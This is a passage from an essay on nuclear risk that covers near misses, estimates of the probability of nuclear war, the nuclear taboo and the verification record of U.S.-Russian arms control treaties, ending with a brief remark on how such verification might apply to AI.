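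The Norwegian rocket incident of January 1995 offers similar evidence of what might have followed Petrov's alarm. Russian radar crews mistook a research rocket for a missile from an American submarine, probably because Norway's advance notice had not reached them. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who followed the rocket's path with a senior general for several minutes until it was clear that it would not land in Russia. The outcome supports Podvig's view that there were further barriers beyond Petrov, though a single rocket in a calm year was an easier test than 1983 would have been.

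No such evidence exists for B-59. If Arkhipov had been on another submarine, Savitsky might have reconsidered or the officers below him might have stopped him, but nobody knows whether they would have. Petrov believed that his colleagues, who were career soldiers trained to follow orders, would have reported his alarm as real. Even if he was right, the later steps could still have prevented a launch, so his presence mattered less than Arkhipov's. The case for luck therefore seems strongest for B-59 and weakest for the NORAD alarms.

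In *What Luck Has to Do With It*, Kalanyos studied the 1983 war scare and found that a lucky escape from nuclear war can also make decision-makers more careful. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he gradually realized many Soviet officials truly feared an American first strike. Pelopidas is less hopeful and argues that governments have not learned what part luck played in such escapes. A near miss can only make leaders more careful if they hear about it, and the Soviet Union kept Petrov's alarm secret for years.

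These barriers may not stay in place. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, before they land. Soviet commanders waited for an explosion, and if procedures have changed, that step might no longer stop a false alarm. Podvig suspects that actual procedures have changed less than the doctrine implies.

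## Estimates of the probability of nuclear war

Near misses show how a nuclear war might start, but not how likely one was. The most direct evidence about the probability is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years.

### What 81 years can rule out

If a nuclear attack has the same probability p every year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one is (1 − p)^81, and the chance of at least one in the next century is 1 − (1 − p)^100.

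| Annual risk | Chance of no attack in 81 years | Chance of an attack in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 rules out only annual risks above about 3.6 percent. Starting the count in 1949, when a second country got the bomb, raises that limit to 3.8 percent. The record is therefore consistent with both a safe order and one that will probably fail within a century. Ruling out a 1 percent annual risk would take 298 years without an attack, or until 2243.

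The record still favors the lower risks. Someone who began by thinking that annual risks of 0.1 percent and 1 percent were equally likely should now give the lower figure about a two-in-three chance and put the probability of a nuclear attack in the next century at about 27 percent.

Another method is to count the Second World War as the one nuclear war and divide by the number of years since. In 2018 that gave a risk of 1 in 72 per year. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, rejected this figure, partly because the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear in 1945. They also objected that people can only look back on histories that someone survived.

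### Whether survivors see a biased sample

The objection comes from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which is mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. In its example, a giant volcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting during some period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, the volcano would erupt on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still had people, 50, or about 9 percent, would have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 9 percent as the true chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

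Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could be alive to observe. They concluded that the historical record deserves no confidence as a guide to the probability of a disaster that would certainly kill everyone. Applied to nuclear war, this would make the 81 years without nuclear war almost worthless as evidence.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He points out that if eruptions were common, people would probably have died out long ago, so their survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. He shows that this evidence lowers the estimated frequency by as much as the shadow argument raises it. Over a long enough record, the frequency that survivors observe is a good guide to the true one.

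Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth from a safe distance and would have noticed if everyone there had died. She can obviously treat a long quiet history as evidence of low risk. People on Earth know the same facts about Earth's past, so they should draw the same conclusion.

The same reasoning can be adapted to near misses. Suppose that historians find eight serious nuclear crises in 80 years, and that each had a 10 percent chance of ending in a war that nobody survived. The natural estimate is one crisis a decade, which makes the risk of war about 1 percent a year. This estimate does not need to be raised to account for worlds that had more crises and were destroyed. The chance of surviving eight crises is 43 percent whether they usually come every five years or every ten, so once the number of crises is known, survival gives no further reason to revise their frequency.

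The 10 percent chance of war in each crisis is an assumption, but the world's survival gives some evidence about the true figure. If the chance had been 50 percent each time, the world would have had only a 0.4 percent chance of surviving all eight crises, so survival is strong evidence against that figure. It is much weaker evidence for distinguishing 10 percent from 1 percent, because at 1 percent the chance of surviving all eight is 92 percent. These correspond to annual risks of war of 1 percent and 0.1 percent, the same two figures that the 81-year record could not distinguish.

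Combining the estimated risks of separate near misses is a useful check on dramatic accounts of them. The online discussion *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes someone who would have given many near misses about a 25 percent chance of ending in war, but who began to doubt those estimates after seeing their combined risk. If each of Chatham House's 13 cases had carried that risk independently, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been about 2 percent.

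Thomas's argument depends on a disputed view about how to reason when an event affects how many people exist. The forum post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* rejects the shadow argument under two rival views, one of which gives extra weight to possible worlds with more people in them. The shadow also matters less for nuclear war than for a disaster that kills everyone, since most nuclear wars would leave many survivors who knew what had happened. The 81 years therefore probably count as evidence, although they are a short record.

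### Estimating each step toward war

Since only one nuclear war has ever happened, some researchers estimate the chance of each step that would lead to another. The engineer Martin Hellman did this for a war between the United States and Russia that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba. He multiplied four numbers:

- the rate of events that could start such a crisis, about 0.06 a year;
- the chance that one of them does, about one in three;
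- the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, between 10 and 50 percent;
- the chance that this grows into full-scale nuclear war, also between 10 and 50 percent.

The resulting estimate is 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. The first two numbers come from history, though Baum and colleagues note that the rate of 0.06 a year is based on just three events in about fifty years. The other two numbers are guesses, and the whole 25-fold range comes from them.

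A fault tree extends this method to several routes to the same disaster. It multiplies the chances of the events that must all happen on each route, then adds the results for the different routes. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built one for a war in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what they believe is retaliation.

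Barrett and colleagues based their estimate on the American warning system. A possible attack led first to a "missile display conference," and between 1977 and 1983 there were from 43 to 255 of these a year. If a different kind of sensor seemed to confirm the attack, officers called a threat assessment conference, which happened twice a year in three of those seven years and never in the other four. The last stage was a missile attack conference with the president. They knew of no American alarm that had reached this stage, and their only Russian example was the alarm over a Norwegian rocket in 1995.

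They gave each unknown quantity a range of values and ran the model 10,000 times. The median estimate was a 0.9 percent chance of inadvertent war each year and the mean was 2 percent, and 90 percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 percent. The model assumes that the systems and procedures it describes have been in place since about 1975. At 7 percent a year, the world would have had about a 2 percent chance of avoiding such a war since then, so the top of the range now looks too high.

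The weakest part of the model is its estimate of the chance that leaders would launch once an alarm reached them. No leader has done this, so Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then adjusted for the cases in which nobody launched. After one such case, this method gives an average chance of one in three that leaders will launch the next time. A high estimate may therefore reflect a lack of data more than evidence that leaders are inclined to launch.

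The model also treats Soviet and Russian procedures as equivalent to American ones. If Podvig is right that Soviet commanders meant to wait for nuclear explosions before launching, the model overstates the danger on that side. But Barrett and colleagues warn that it leaves out many ways the system could fail.

The model is more useful for comparing policies, because uncertainty about the chance of a launch affects both sides of the comparison. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check an alarm, and the model's median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent. Governments seem to do little of this analysis themselves. The research organization RAND, which built its own simple fault trees, found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

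Baum and colleagues later tried to cover every kind of nuclear war between states. They described 14 scenarios, some beginning with a deliberate first strike and others with a false belief that an attack was under way. They also listed 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. They declined to give a probability because that would require judging how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about this.

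### What experts and forecasters think

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the largest survey on the probability of nuclear war. The survey asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The respondents were nuclear experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters," people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

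| Group | Number | Median | Middle half of answers | Annual risk implied by the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% |

The annual figures assume a constant risk from 2024 to 2045. If that risk continued for a century, the experts' median would imply a 22 percent chance of such a catastrophe and the superforecasters' about 5 percent. A quarter of the experts put the probability by 2045 at 18.5 percent or more, which implies an annual risk of at least 1 percent. The 81-year record is compatible with all of these figures.

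The question excludes smaller nuclear attacks, and the respondents did not think one attack would necessarily lead to a catastrophe. The median expert would quadruple their forecast after learning that a country would deliberately use a nuclear weapon by 2030. A forecast of 5 percent would then rise to 20 percent, leaving an 80 percent chance of avoiding 10 million deaths.

Most of the evidence for the superforecasters' skill comes from questions that were settled within six months, so it may not justify trusting them more than the experts. The experts know more about the subject, but few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Both groups found the task hard. Williams and colleagues had to discard at least one answer from 50 of the 151 respondents because it contradicted the person's other answers or written reasoning.

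Earlier surveys are difficult to compare because they covered different events. In a 2005 survey, 79 security experts gave a median 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and most thought terrorists were the more likely attackers. No attack occurred, which was the more likely outcome under a 20 percent forecast. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the survey's design raised the estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reported on a tournament with 169 forecasters. The median probability that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least 10 percent by 2100 was 8 percent among the 12 specialists who answered and 4 percent among 88 superforecasters.

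Forecasts over shorter periods agree no better. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon during the following month. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). A separate group, whose forecasts appear in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 percent and thought an accident or false alarm was the most likely cause. No nuclear war began that year, but that outcome would have been very likely even if the true risk had been ten times higher.

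### When the risk changes from year to year

The calculations so far have assumed that the risk is constant, but hardly anyone believes it is. The median expert in the 2024 survey gave a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and would roughly double the forecast of catastrophe if it did. The same expert would triple the forecast if Russia and NATO fought. Baum and colleagues explain that tension makes wars and crises more frequent and leaders more likely to believe a false alarm, so the dangers rise together and multiply.

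If the annual risk of nuclear war varies, decades without one constrain only estimates of the total risk the world has faced so far. Suppose that the Cuban missile crisis carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, the low end of Kennedy's estimate, and that each of the other years carried a 0.1 percent chance. The chance of reaching the present without a war would have been about 62 percent, so this history fits the record better than a constant annual risk of 1 percent does. If no such crisis happens again, the chance of war in the next century is about 10 percent. If two do, it is about 60 percent. Both cases share the same past, so judging which is more likely requires a political forecast.

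The risk could also fall. If it began at 1 percent a year and shrank by a fiftieth of its value every year, the chance that a nuclear war would ever happen would be about 39 percent, whereas a constant risk would make war almost certain eventually. Better safeguards might produce a decline like this. The median expert thought that six proposed measures, including a crisis communications network for all nuclear states, would together halve the risk of catastrophe by 2045, but the median estimate of the network's chance of adoption was only 15 percent.

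None of this refutes the possibility claim, which would hold even if the annual risk was 3 percent and the nuclear states were lucky. The reliability claim requires the risk to be low and stay low. The superforecasters' median is the most favorable of the survey's three, but it supports the reliability claim only if one accepts a 5 percent chance per century of more than 10 million deaths. One must also expect the politics of the next hundred years to be no more dangerous than the forecasters expected for the next twenty.

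## Documents, surveys and experiments on the nuclear taboo

Any forecast of nuclear war depends partly on what has held leaders back so far. If fear of retaliation was the only cause, a leader who expects to get away with a nuclear attack has no reason to hold back. A moral taboo on nuclear weapons might restrain even that leader. Such a taboo would also be a clear case of restraint without a sovereign, since nobody can punish a great power for breaking it.

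### Wars in which the enemy could not retaliate

Either fear of nuclear retaliation or a taboo could explain why two nuclear states avoid attacking each other. Wars against opponents without nuclear weapons are a better test because they largely remove that fear. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) compared four such American cases: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. She searched the records for officials who mentioned a taboo or called nuclear use simply wrong, and compared this with what they said about targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war.

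She found no taboo in 1945, when most officials who knew about the bomb assumed they would use it as soon as it was ready. Five years later, Chinese troops entered the Korean War and threatened American forces with defeat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had military reasons for not using atomic bombs. They had few to spare, saw few good targets, and feared that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. A State Department official also warned that the world would react far worse to atomic bombing than to conventional bombing with the same results. He wrote that people saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning."

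The most persuasive evidence for the taboo comes from two men who wanted to get rid of it. In 1953, when the United States had more than a thousand atomic weapons, President Eisenhower thought using them would be a cheap way to end the Korean War. He agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" around these weapons "would have to be destroyed." Dulles admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb." They said this privately to their advisers, so they had little reason to invent a constraint they disliked.

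In May 1953, however, the National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks failed. China accepted terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald thinks the taboo allowed time for this to happen, but she partly credits Chinese forbearance for the outcome. Korea therefore shows that a young taboo could make leaders hesitate, but not that it would have stopped them from using the weapons.

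The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had very little to do with that decision. He thought that nuclear strikes on ports, bridges and railways might have killed fewer people than the war did. Officials still had a military reason for caution, because they worried that such strikes could bring China into the war. But Robert McNamara, the former secretary of defense, insisted in 1997 that nuclear use had been "neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable."

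In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, ran something close to an experiment on the taboo when he described hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. Each weapon would use a nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles or conventional munitions, so the target would suffer only conventional damage. In one version the explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners rejected every version because they objected to the nuclear explosion itself, regardless of its effect on the enemy.

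In 1969 President Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger and a few associates planned Duck Hook, a massive attack on North Vietnam that might have included nuclear strikes on its supply routes. Nixon canceled it after huge antiwar protests that October. Tannenwald sees little reason to doubt that he would have used small nuclear weapons if he could have done so secretly. If she is right, other people's beliefs about nuclear weapons restrained Nixon even though he did not share them.

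By the Gulf War, American officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons. When the secretary of defense raised the option, General Colin Powell answered, "Let's not even think about nukes." President George H. W. Bush privately decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical ones. The Gulf War is a weaker test of the taboo than Vietnam, because the United States and its allies could win without nuclear weapons.

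Tannenwald replies that the United States had good conventional alternatives partly because its leaders had long treated nuclear weapons as a last resort. She argues similarly that moral reluctance may have slowed the planning that would have identified suitable targets in Korea. Both arguments are plausible, but they make her theory harder to test, because if the taboo can explain the military reasons for restraint as well as the moral ones, it is difficult to say what evidence would count against it.

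### A taboo or a tradition

The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers the more modest term "tradition" to "taboo". In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), he argued that leaders hold back largely because using the bomb would ruin their country's reputation, and that each further year of restraint strengthens the precedent. Leaders can weigh a tradition against what a nuclear attack would achieve, whereas a taboo keeps them from seriously considering the attack.

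Nixon's behavior fits Paul's account better, and McNamara's fits Tannenwald's. The difference affects how reliable the restraint is, because a tradition that rests on reputation, as in Paul's account, should give way when a leader has enough to gain or stops caring what others think. In a 2005 article, Tannenwald noted that theorists who explain everything by self-interest could also accept a taboo as a sensible convention about weapons that no one can defend against.

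Her documents come from only one country. She concedes that an open democracy may be an easier case for norms than a dictatorship, and that governments such as Israel's or Pakistan's may respect the taboo only because others believe in it. Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan without using them. But neither war threatened the nuclear state's survival, so these cases show little about what leaders would do in a war that did.

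Craig attributes the peace between the superpowers to fear of nuclear war, and observes that states still routinely launch major wars against countries without nuclear weapons. These countries have been spared nuclear attack but not invasion. Tannenwald points out that the taboo may even have made other kinds of destruction easier to accept in the Gulf War. The United States and its allies wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians died of disease and lack of medical care.

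### What people choose in experiments

Opinion polls seemed to confirm that the American public had come to hold a nuclear taboo. In 1945, 85 percent approved of the atomic bombing of Japan, but by 2015 only 45 percent did, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. Respondents in these polls did not have to choose between using the bomb and losing American soldiers.

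In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how much people's choice between nuclear and conventional weapons depends on which is more likely to work. They gave Americans a fictional news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The United States could destroy it with either type of weapon, and both would kill about the same number of civilians. About one person in five preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90 percent chance of success, and about half did when the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 percent. Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and that its attitudes depend largely on judgments of military usefulness.

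Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, used a scenario closer to the choice the United States faced in 1945. They surveyed a representative sample of Americans in July 2015 (Stanford News, 2017). In the scenario, Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can continue a ground invasion that will kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians to force a surrender.

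Fifty-six percent preferred the nuclear strike to the invasion. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino summarize the results for a separate group, who were told that conventional bombs would kill the same 100,000 people. In that group, 67 percent preferred bombing to the invasion. The 11-point gap is a rough measure of aversion to nuclear weapons themselves, and it suggests that this aversion exists but changed the choice of only about one person in nine. About 59 percent said they would approve if the president ordered the nuclear strike, and the figure was about the same when the expected death toll was 2 million.

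Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, varied the number of American soldiers at risk. In autumn 2024 they gave 2,957 American adults one of fourteen versions of the Iran story. When the story did not mention American deaths, 14 percent preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. When continuing the war would kill 40,000 Americans, 50 percent did. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 15 to 36 percent. More than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear attack even to save 100 soldiers.

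Even when the most soldiers were at risk, support for the smaller strike was below the 56 percent that Sagan and Valentino had found with half as many at risk. This is not good evidence that the taboo has grown stronger, because Slovic and colleagues recruited paid online volunteers, with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

Support for a nuclear strike depended heavily on personality. Slovic and colleagues asked about eight attitudes, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. People who held at least five were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who held one or none. Support also depended on the options offered. Some respondents first compared the ground war only with a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million people. When Slovic and colleagues added a strike that would kill 100,000, more of these respondents supported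 using a nuclear weapon. An adviser might have the same effect on a president by presenting a terrible option beside a less terrible one.

Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino reported in 2022 that many people in Britain, France and Israel, like many Americans, would accept nuclear use when it had a military advantage. Schwartz (2024) ran experiments in the United States and India, using scenarios such as a war with Iran or a terrorist group's buried weapons laboratory. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, and he varied which country used the bomb. He reported in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use by a foreign country, and that support was no lower when an ally or partner used the bomb than when their own government did.

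This result bears on Tannenwald's cases, because Dulles and Nixon thought that if the United States used nuclear weapons, foreign outrage would do it too much harm. American diplomats had made the same prediction in 1950. If Schwartz's respondents reacted to a real attack as they did in the surveys, the attacker might face less outrage from friendly countries than those leaders expected. But the surveys covered only two countries, and neither measured how people would react to pictures of the victims.

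### Voters and officials

The surveys do not directly test what Tannenwald found in the archives. She studied officials who knew the alternatives and would have to live with the results, whereas a survey respondent spends a few minutes on a hypothetical war and bears no responsibility for the answer. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such scenarios leave out the real political stakes. They based their own experiment on Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons during the 2016 election campaign.

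In a real crisis, lawyers, generals, allies and human rights groups would argue about the decision in public. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* describes a repeat of the Iran survey with 2,500 Americans. Support for attacking civilians was much lower among those who saw legal and ethical arguments before choosing. Respondents also gave more nuanced answers when they were not forced to choose between two unacceptable options. One of the researchers wrote in *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians* (2019) that such information turned a majority for saturation bombing into a majority against it. Because that result concerns conventional bombs, it shows that argument can strengthen the norm against killing civilians, but only suggests that it would do the same for the nuclear taboo. A wartime government would also make its own arguments for the strike.

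*Nuclear Shibboleths* argues more broadly that theoretical problems limit what the survey research can explain about past restraint or predict about the future. One such problem is that a norm can work without most voters believing in it. If officers do not draw up nuclear options and advisers do not present them, a president may never face the choice the survey respondents faced. The planners who rejected Cohen's weapons and the general who dismissed Cheney's question in 1990 both had this effect.

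Some evidence suggests that officials are more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied Cold War war games in which American officials and officers played out imaginary crises. He found in 2018 that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents that had none. Unlike a questionnaire, a war game has experienced people respond to a developing crisis and argue with one another, though it is still not a war.

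The reluctance of officials is less reassuring in a country like the United States, where the president can order a nuclear attack without anyone's consent. If voters have only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, they may elect a president who shares their view and can replace reluctant advisers. Eisenhower wanted to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon when he took office, only eight years after Hiroshima.

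### The norm in 2026

*Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) traces the norm of non-use to the 1950s and 1960s, when atmospheric tests and memories of Hiroshima persuaded many people that nuclear weapons were different from other arms. In Woolf's account, the norm reserves them for "only the most extreme circumstances." This is closer to Paul's tradition than to an absolute taboo, because each government decides which circumstances are extreme enough.

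Woolf, an arms control specialist at the Atlantic Council, thinks the system of deterrence and restraint is under strain. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026, no talks on a replacement are under way, and nuclear states seem to be relying on their weapons more. With the treaties gone, she wants governments to rely more on informal norms, and suggests they begin by repeating their past statements about the dangers of nuclear competition.

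Such statements are easy to make. In January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The next month Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. It has not used a nuclear weapon there, although Ukraine has none to retaliate with. Ukraine is therefore another case of the kind Tannenwald looked for, but a less clear one, because Russian leaders also had to consider how NATO would respond.

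d’Ambruoso calls deterrence and the taboo a "double proof" against nuclear use, because one can hold if the other fails. That is a real advantage when both apply. Against a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally, the taboo has to do most of the work. The two safeguards may also fail together. A government that believes it is about to be destroyed has less to fear from retaliation and, under the norm as Woolf describes it, an accepted excuse.

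The American documents are good evidence that catastrophic weapons can be restrained without a world state. Officials who could have used nuclear weapons without fear of a nuclear reply held back, though no world state forced them to, and some did so because they or others thought it wrong. The evidence that such restraint is reliable is much weaker, since the surveys suggest that public support for the norm falls as losses in a war mount, which is also when a leader would be most tempted to break it.

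The norm against using nuclear weapons rests partly on the threat that a violator would lose allies, trade and standing. Nobody knows whether other governments would carry out that threat, because no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. In 1952 General Kenneth Nichols, a senior Pentagon expert on nuclear weapons, urged his superiors to use some in Korea, partly to show that the United States was willing to use any weapon it had. If a government used nuclear weapons now, won its war and kept its allies, the next leader to consider using them would have much less reason to hold back.

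## The record of nuclear arms control treaties

From 1972 onward, the United States and the Soviet Union signed several treaties limiting the weapons they relied on to deter each other. No court or police force could enforce them, so they are a fairly direct test of Hobbes's view that covenants fail without a sovereign to punish whoever breaks them.

### How New START worked

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, was the last of the series and took effect in 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

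Under New START, the United States and Russia gave each other lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year and reported changes in between. Each side could check the other's lists with satellites, which both had promised not to obstruct, and with up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile, and their hosts opened its nose so that the inspectors could count the warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design.

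Under New START, a joint commission discussed complaints but could not impose a penalty. The only sanction was that a government that believed the other was cheating could withdraw on three months' notice and enlarge its own forces. This gave each side some reason to comply, because a few dozen hidden warheads would have added little to the 1,550 deployed warheads it was allowed, and a buildup large enough to matter would have been hard to hide for long.

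Inspections stopped during the 2020 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the data exchanges too, though it promised to keep to the limits. David Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, suspects Russia may have added warheads to its missiles since then. Without inspections, American officials had no good way to check.

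### A treaty to stay vulnerable

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide missile defenses. It let each superpower defend two small areas, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors per area. Each government thus agreed to leave nearly all its people exposed to the other's missiles.

Limiting missile defenses makes sense if retaliation is what prevents war. If a country had 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroyed 850, an attacker with defenses that could stop 150 warheads could block everything the victim had left. The same defenses would hardly matter against all 1,000. They would therefore be most useful to whoever struck first, and the other side would have to build more missiles to overcome them.

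Krepon (2021) writes that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty "reflected reality." The available defenses did not work well, Congress was divided over them, and the Pentagon preferred to spend its money on offense. President Nixon had strong doubts about the ban but no good alternative, and only two senators voted against it.

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement, signed alongside the ABM Treaty, that froze the number of missile launchers. It didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both sides kept adding them. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, points out that the largest buildup of Soviet missiles able to destroy American forces came after the ABM Treaty, although American officials had hoped the treaty would make such a buildup unnecessary. He concludes that Moscow never shared the American idea of stability and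 signed to hold back American technology.

He may be right about Soviet motives, but the ABM Treaty did not depend on shared motives. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once, and that the treaty's supporters variously wanted disarmament, stability and advantage. Neither side built a national missile defense for thirty years. The treaty ended in 2002 when President George W. Bush withdrew, and Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

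### The fall in arsenals

| Treaty | What it limited | How each side checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Number of missile launchers | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defenses | Satellites | US withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and inspections | US withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations |
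| START, 1991 | 6,000 long-range warheads each, under its counting rules | Satellites, data and inspections | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Satellites, data and inspections | Expired in 2026 |

The American stockpile peaked at an estimated 31,000 warheads and the Soviet stockpile at about 40,000. The United States and Russia now have roughly 4,000 each, not counting retired warheads. The world total, including retired warheads, has fallen by about 83 percent since 1986.

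Treaties account for only part of the reduction in nuclear arsenals. The American stockpile peaked in the 1960s and had shrunk by about a quarter by the mid-1980s, before any treaty required cuts in warheads. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. Even START and New START limited only what the two sides deployed, so neither government had to dismantle the warheads it took off its missiles.

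Woolf observes that the U.S.-Soviet agreements of the 1970s limited launchers without reducing warheads, and that deep cuts came only as relations improved. The two governments may have decided that they needed fewer weapons and then written the lower numbers into treaties. If so, the treaties did not cause the decision, but they may have made it easier to carry out, since each side could see that the other was cutting too.

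### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Arms races waste money that both sides could spend on something else, so it is odd that governments rarely agree to stop. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments refuse because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack. They think the usual explanation, fear of cheating, cannot be the whole explanation, because a government could let inspectors go anywhere at any time.

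In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other monitors it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state will keep its promise if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, G is what the cheater gains from the new weapons compared with being caught, and k is the cost of building them. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, because the reward ends once the other state catches the attempt or discovers the finished weapons.

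If λ is 10 percent, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1, monitors need to detect about 39 percent of attempts. If the gain from cheating doubles to 200, they need to detect about 94 percent. This is one reason a limit of several hundred weapons is easier to agree on than a limit of zero, where a few hidden bombs could decide a war. It also makes the American Joint Chiefs' worry about a "99% guarantee" in 1946 seem more reasonable.

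Above some level of openness, the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal. If that level is lower than the minimum needed to deter cheating, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would gain from one.

The model explains the form of the Cold War treaties quite well. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded eight years later because by then satellites could count missile silos without the other side's permission. The INF missiles were smaller and mobile, so verification required inspections. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere," then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at only one missile production site in the Soviet Union, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of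 the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The covers on New START's warheads served a similar purpose.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq before the 2003 war. Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons left, but he obstructed inspections of his palaces and security services. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. Washington took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

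The model explains the collapse of treaties less well. Satellites have improved since the 1970s, which should have made agreements easier to keep. The model also assumes that governments will punish the cheating they detect. Around 2008, Russia began testing a missile that violated the INF Treaty, but the United States did not withdraw until 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank skeptical of arms control, complains that the US government tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process.

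The best-monitored weapons were large, slow to build and unlike anything civilian, which matters for the transfer claim. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons with a similar effect, because they are big and easy to tell apart from civilian ships. AI software seems closer to cyber weapons, though the data centers that run it are easier to see.

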